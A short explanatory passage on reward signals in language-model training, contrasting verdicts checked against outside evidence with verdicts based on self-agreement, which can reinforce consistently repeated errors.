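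The source of the verdicts matters most when a model repeats the same error. If a program checks claims against outside evidence, a false claim lowers the reward no matter how consistently the model makes it. If the reward instead depends on whether the model agrees with itself, a consistent error is rewarded as much as a well-known fact, and training can make the model even more likely to repeat it.
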